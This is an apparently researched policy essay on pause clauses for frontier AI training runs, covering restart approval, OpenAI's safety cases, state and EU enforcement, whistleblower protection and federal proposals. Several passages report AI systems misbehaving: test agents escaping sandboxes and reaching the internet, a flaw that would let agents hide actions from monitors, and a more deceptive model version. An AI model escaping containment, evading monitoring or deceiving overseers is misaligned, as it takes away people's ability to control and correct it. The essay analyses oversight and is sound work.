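The cost of a short stop need not be an obstacle. Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. A false alarm that pauses the run for an hour wastes about $100,000, plus the time needed to restart. Fifty such alarms in a year would cost $5 million, or about 0.6 per cent of the year's computing bill. An hour's pause on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig would have cost a similar amount, roughly $42,000, since the rig cost its operator about $1 million a day. A two-week stop to the training run would cost $33.6 million in idle chips, and more if it delayed a product, so it would be reasonable to require a senior manager to approve it.

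People can't stop work over a hazard they haven't noticed, and hazards are much harder to see in AI development. A repair crew can see traffic, and a driller has a gauge, even if he misreads it. According to thezvi, OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and detected this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

Access to information matters for the same reason. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised its unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and other staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic wants to protect sensitive details as it grows, but fewer people will be able to notice a mistake.

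Blame for a false alarm could fall heavily on one person. Operators hand back leaking pipes every day, so one who does it doesn't stand out. But an engineer who halts a company's most important run will be remembered for it, and may have delayed the work of hundreds of people who own shares in the company. Anthropic's policy protects employees who report a breach but does not mention those who stop a run over a danger that turns out not to exist.

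Havinga and colleagues warn that stop-work policies often turn the right to stop into a duty, which lets a company hold workers responsible for an accident they failed to prevent. A junior engineer should not be held responsible for a disaster just because they could have stopped the work.

A developer could start with a system closer to Toyota's cord. Any engineer working on a run could call for help without having to justify it, and the run would pause automatically if a second person had not resolved the concern within, say, 15 minutes. The pause would last an hour at most unless someone with more authority extended it. The company could publish how often staff used the system, and investigate if they never did.

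This would suit sudden problems, such as an agent probing a network it should not be able to reach, but would do little about a doubt that develops more slowly, like the one over Astra.

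## Who decides that work may resume, and who can enforce the clause?

The AI developers that paused in 2026 also decided for themselves when to resume. Regulators decided when the Davis-Besse reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX could operate again, and set conditions that the companies could not relax. Some laws now let governments fine an AI developer for breaking its own safety policy, but no American law yet clearly lets an agency halt a training run until the developer fixes a problem.

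### Restarts with and without a regulator

| Restart | What the company had to show | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, March 2004 | Why staff had missed the corrosion, a sound vessel head, working safety equipment, and managers who act on reported problems | The NRC's regional administrator, advised by a special oversight panel |
| Boeing 737 MAX, November 2020 | Software that compares two sensors and lets pilots override it, safer wiring, and new pilot training | The head of the FAA |
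| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | New security requirements for training, and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's most capable models, October 2026 | Enough added safeguards to make OpenAI confident | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run, due January 2027 | Enough progress on security and alignment to satisfy Anthropic | Anthropic |

The NRC's panel wrote a checklist for Davis-Besse, and working through it exposed faults unrelated to the corrosion. In an accident, debris could have blocked the supply of recirculated cooling water or damaged the high-pressure pumps. FirstEnergy had to fix both problems. In December 2003 inspectors still found weaknesses in how the control room crews worked, which delayed approval again. When the NRC allowed the restart, two years after workers had found the hole, it also ordered annual outside assessments for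 five years.

Boeing hoped to return the 737 MAX to service by the end of 2019. The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, told the company this was unrealistic, and the grounding lasted 20 months. The agency published the proposed changes for comment, and Dickson flew the aircraft himself before signing the order that ended the grounding. Even then, airlines had to test the sensors and fly each stored aircraft without passengers.

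Both agencies had earlier let the danger continue, so requiring a regulator's approval does not guarantee a good decision. But neither company could end the stop just by deciding that its own repairs were good enough.

OpenAI's conditions for its largest run were much looser. On 18 August it wrote that before resuming, it would study smaller runs, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later and said on 1 September that the new requirements were in place. It described those requirements but did not say what results would meet them.

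The company did publish tests of Astra. In one, an automatic reviewer blocked an action Astra attempted, and the model never tried to get round the refusal. That is encouraging, but the restarted run was meant to produce later versions of Astra, and further training can change a model's behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor.

OpenAI's evidence for the October restart was more useful because it included failures. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cites a company statement that, during the pause, test agents had escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and said the tests had found no easy route to the internet that its monitors would miss. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to use, or one that the monitors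 would notice.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, had also found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

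A developer could improve on this without a regulator by publishing its restart conditions on the day it stops work and having an outside reviewer report on each one before work resumes. OpenAI's test results suggest that a developer could do this without revealing exactly how its defences work.

### OpenAI's plan for safety cases

On 28 September 2026, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI proposed working towards safety cases as a more formal way to decide whether a run should continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to development as well as deployment, so a developer would have to explain why a model was safe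 enough to train.

The initial guidelines from OpenAI cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. A developer would have to address four main subjects before continuing a run:

- **Training.** Staff and AI agents check the tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating. They also track whether the model recognises tests, and set a level at which this would block the run.
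- **Containment.** Teams use versions of the model taken from the run to attack its own restricted environment and every service it could reach.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for harmful actions, and the developer stores records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- **Incidents.** The developer investigates misaligned behaviour and can trace where the model's output went, for example into training data for another model.

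Several senior leaders would judge the safety case, and each could veto the run. They would include the head of the research group, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That would give them a personal reason to care about safety, but it might also discourage them from reporting small incidents.

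Three vetoes offer less protection if everyone relies on the same evidence. Suppose each reviewer has an even chance of spotting a serious flaw. If they judge independently, at least one will spot it 87.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5³). That falls to 50 per cent if they depend so heavily on the same test that they all spot the flaw or all miss it. The three leaders are also employed by the company whose work a veto would delay.

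The blogger thezvi welcomed the proposal but would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff. He worries that a list of known problems will miss new ones, and wants developers to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. He doubts that completing the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model.

He also quotes a more basic objection from Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes that training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan would allow training only if the company could guarantee that it would not interfere with other people's systems. No developer can give an absolute guarantee, but he is right that the burden of proof should fall on the developer, because a safety case is useful only if the run stops when the argument for it is weak.

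OpenAI proposes pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. This would not have worked on 20 September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run continued for about two and a half hours. The automatic pause should depend on whether someone has resolved the alert.

By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, but it does not appear to have published one. Its board could demand to see them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, says the board's Safety and Security Committee has, at least supposedly, an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. OpenAI did not mention the committee in its announcements about the August restart.

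### Can a state fine a developer for breaking its own policy?

California can enforce such a clause under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

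The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public allegation of a breach. It could expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in fines, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). Such fines would still be small for a company of OpenAI's size. A run on 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $1 million every ten hours, so a company that considered only the fine could find it cheaper to break a clause than to pause for a day. A company might worry more about a public finding that it had broken the law.

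SB 53 also lets the developer decide what to promise. The developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. This helps outsiders notice a revision, but a developer that reinterprets a clause without changing its wording has no new text to publish.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and follows California's approach more closely. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, which could help a regulator find breaches a company has not disclosed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state measures all focus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks. None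 of them sets a capability threshold at which every company must stop.

In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's guardrails. The motion may fail, and thezvi notes doubts about whether such an order would be constitutional. But a court order, unlike a fine, could stop work directly.

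### Protection for people who report a breach

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

This protects the employee but does not stop the work. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

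Contact with outside safety groups is less clearly protected. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

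OpenAI denies that it fired three safety researchers for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and committed a "significant breach of trust". Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence. But SB 53 would probably not protect a disclosure to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management.

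### The European Union's stronger powers

The EU's AI Act gives regulators more power than any of these state laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

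These powers are strongest once a company offers a model in Europe. The Commission would find it much harder to supervise an unreleased model in an American data centre. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to show how the company complies with the law, covers models deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, when the risk comes from models getting round oversight. Several of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing, before release.

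Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter has its own pause clause, under which a company may proceed with development or release only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. The company sets the criteria for "acceptable", subject to the Commission's supervision.

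### Voluntary checks in the United States

On 29 September 2026 the chief executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Embedded evaluators are a more practical check. They work inside the company but for an independent organisation, so they can see problems that the company might leave out of a report. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. Employees may share most information with them, but not model architectures. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that in OpenAI's own pilot, the company redacted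 some of what METR could publish.

Anthropic has a legitimate reason to protect its designs, since a leak could help competitors. But the researchers fired by OpenAI had warned that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. If evaluators cannot examine the architecture, they may learn of that danger only after it affects a model's behaviour. Nothing published gives evaluators the power to stop a run, although their findings could persuade a board or a regulator to act.

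Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Developers could share standards only if they measured danger in the same way.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

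Perplexity is attractive because a developer can calculate it often and with little computing power. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. For now, the new body could probably do little more than criticise or expel a member that ignored its standards.

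### Amodei's proposal for federal powers

In June 2026, Dario Amodei argued that Congress should let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails mandatory safety tests, as it can with an aircraft, according to *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026).

Anthropic's accompanying plan would apply only to developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside testers would examine four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that these companies would have to hire an independent evaluator within six months.

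His November proposal covers earlier stages. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing it further. A new model would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A qualified agency could extend the wait.

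A 60- or 90-day wait would restrict developers far more than Anthropic's own 14-day trial. If a company finished a new model every ten weeks, a 60-day wait would leave only ten days to use each model in this research before the next one arrived. With a 90-day wait, the next model would arrive before the company could use the current one in this research, though it could still use older ones.

Brivael Le Pogam objects that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and none about aligning the officials who could shut it down. The June order against Fable 5 lends some support to his worry about overreach, because the Commerce Department issued it without a published safety standard. LawAI, a think tank, argues that using powers designed for other purposes, without due process for the affected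 company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix. A law with clear criteria and a right of appeal could therefore restrain officials as well as developers.

The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) raises the question of who would benefit most from Amodei's rules. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds partly answer Le Pogam's other complaint, that the rules would shut out newcomers, because they would exempt small start-ups. But the largest developers have most of the technical knowledge a new agency would need, so they could still influence its tests in their favour.

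Other critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control. In his review of the November essay, thezvi supports its general direction but doubts that audits and risk reports would have "teeth", because a determined company could game them. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum, leave states free to go further in most areas, and let people harmed by AI continue to sue.

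Congress has so far considered less demanding measures. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It grew out of an earlier draft, described in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, that would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, accept audits by licensed private organisations and report hazards the auditors found.

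The details of an approval process matter as much as the agency's formal powers. In one federal framework, government testers would have to evaluate each model before release, but they could not block it. The company could release the model if the testers missed their deadline, whereas a missed deadline at a nuclear plant leads to a shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such an evaluation requirement would have force only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up.

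### Will companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Lawyers may advise a developer to replace "will halt" with "may consider halting". The law also puts the most cautious developer at the greatest legal risk, because a company with no pause clause cannot be punished for breaking one.

There are early signs of this problem. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a legal compliance document as well as the policy they describe as their main approach to severe risk. thezvi sees Anthropic's compliance document as evidence that a company will make one submission for the law and another "for real". OpenAI published its compliance document in May 2026, three months after the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

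The two companies may have separated their legal documents from their main policies because a legal document has to follow the definitions in the law, while an internal policy can be more experimental. No public evidence shows that either company did so to avoid liability. A court might treat the main policy as part of the company's legal framework, but if it did not, the company could violate its strictest pause clause without violating SB 53.

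Lawmakers could limit this incentive by requiring every large developer to have a pause clause and specifying its minimum contents. The EU's code does part of this, since a signatory cannot delete the rule against proceeding when risks are unacceptable. But the signatory can still choose a lenient definition of "acceptable", so a stronger law would also set the condition, the evidence and the terms for restarting.
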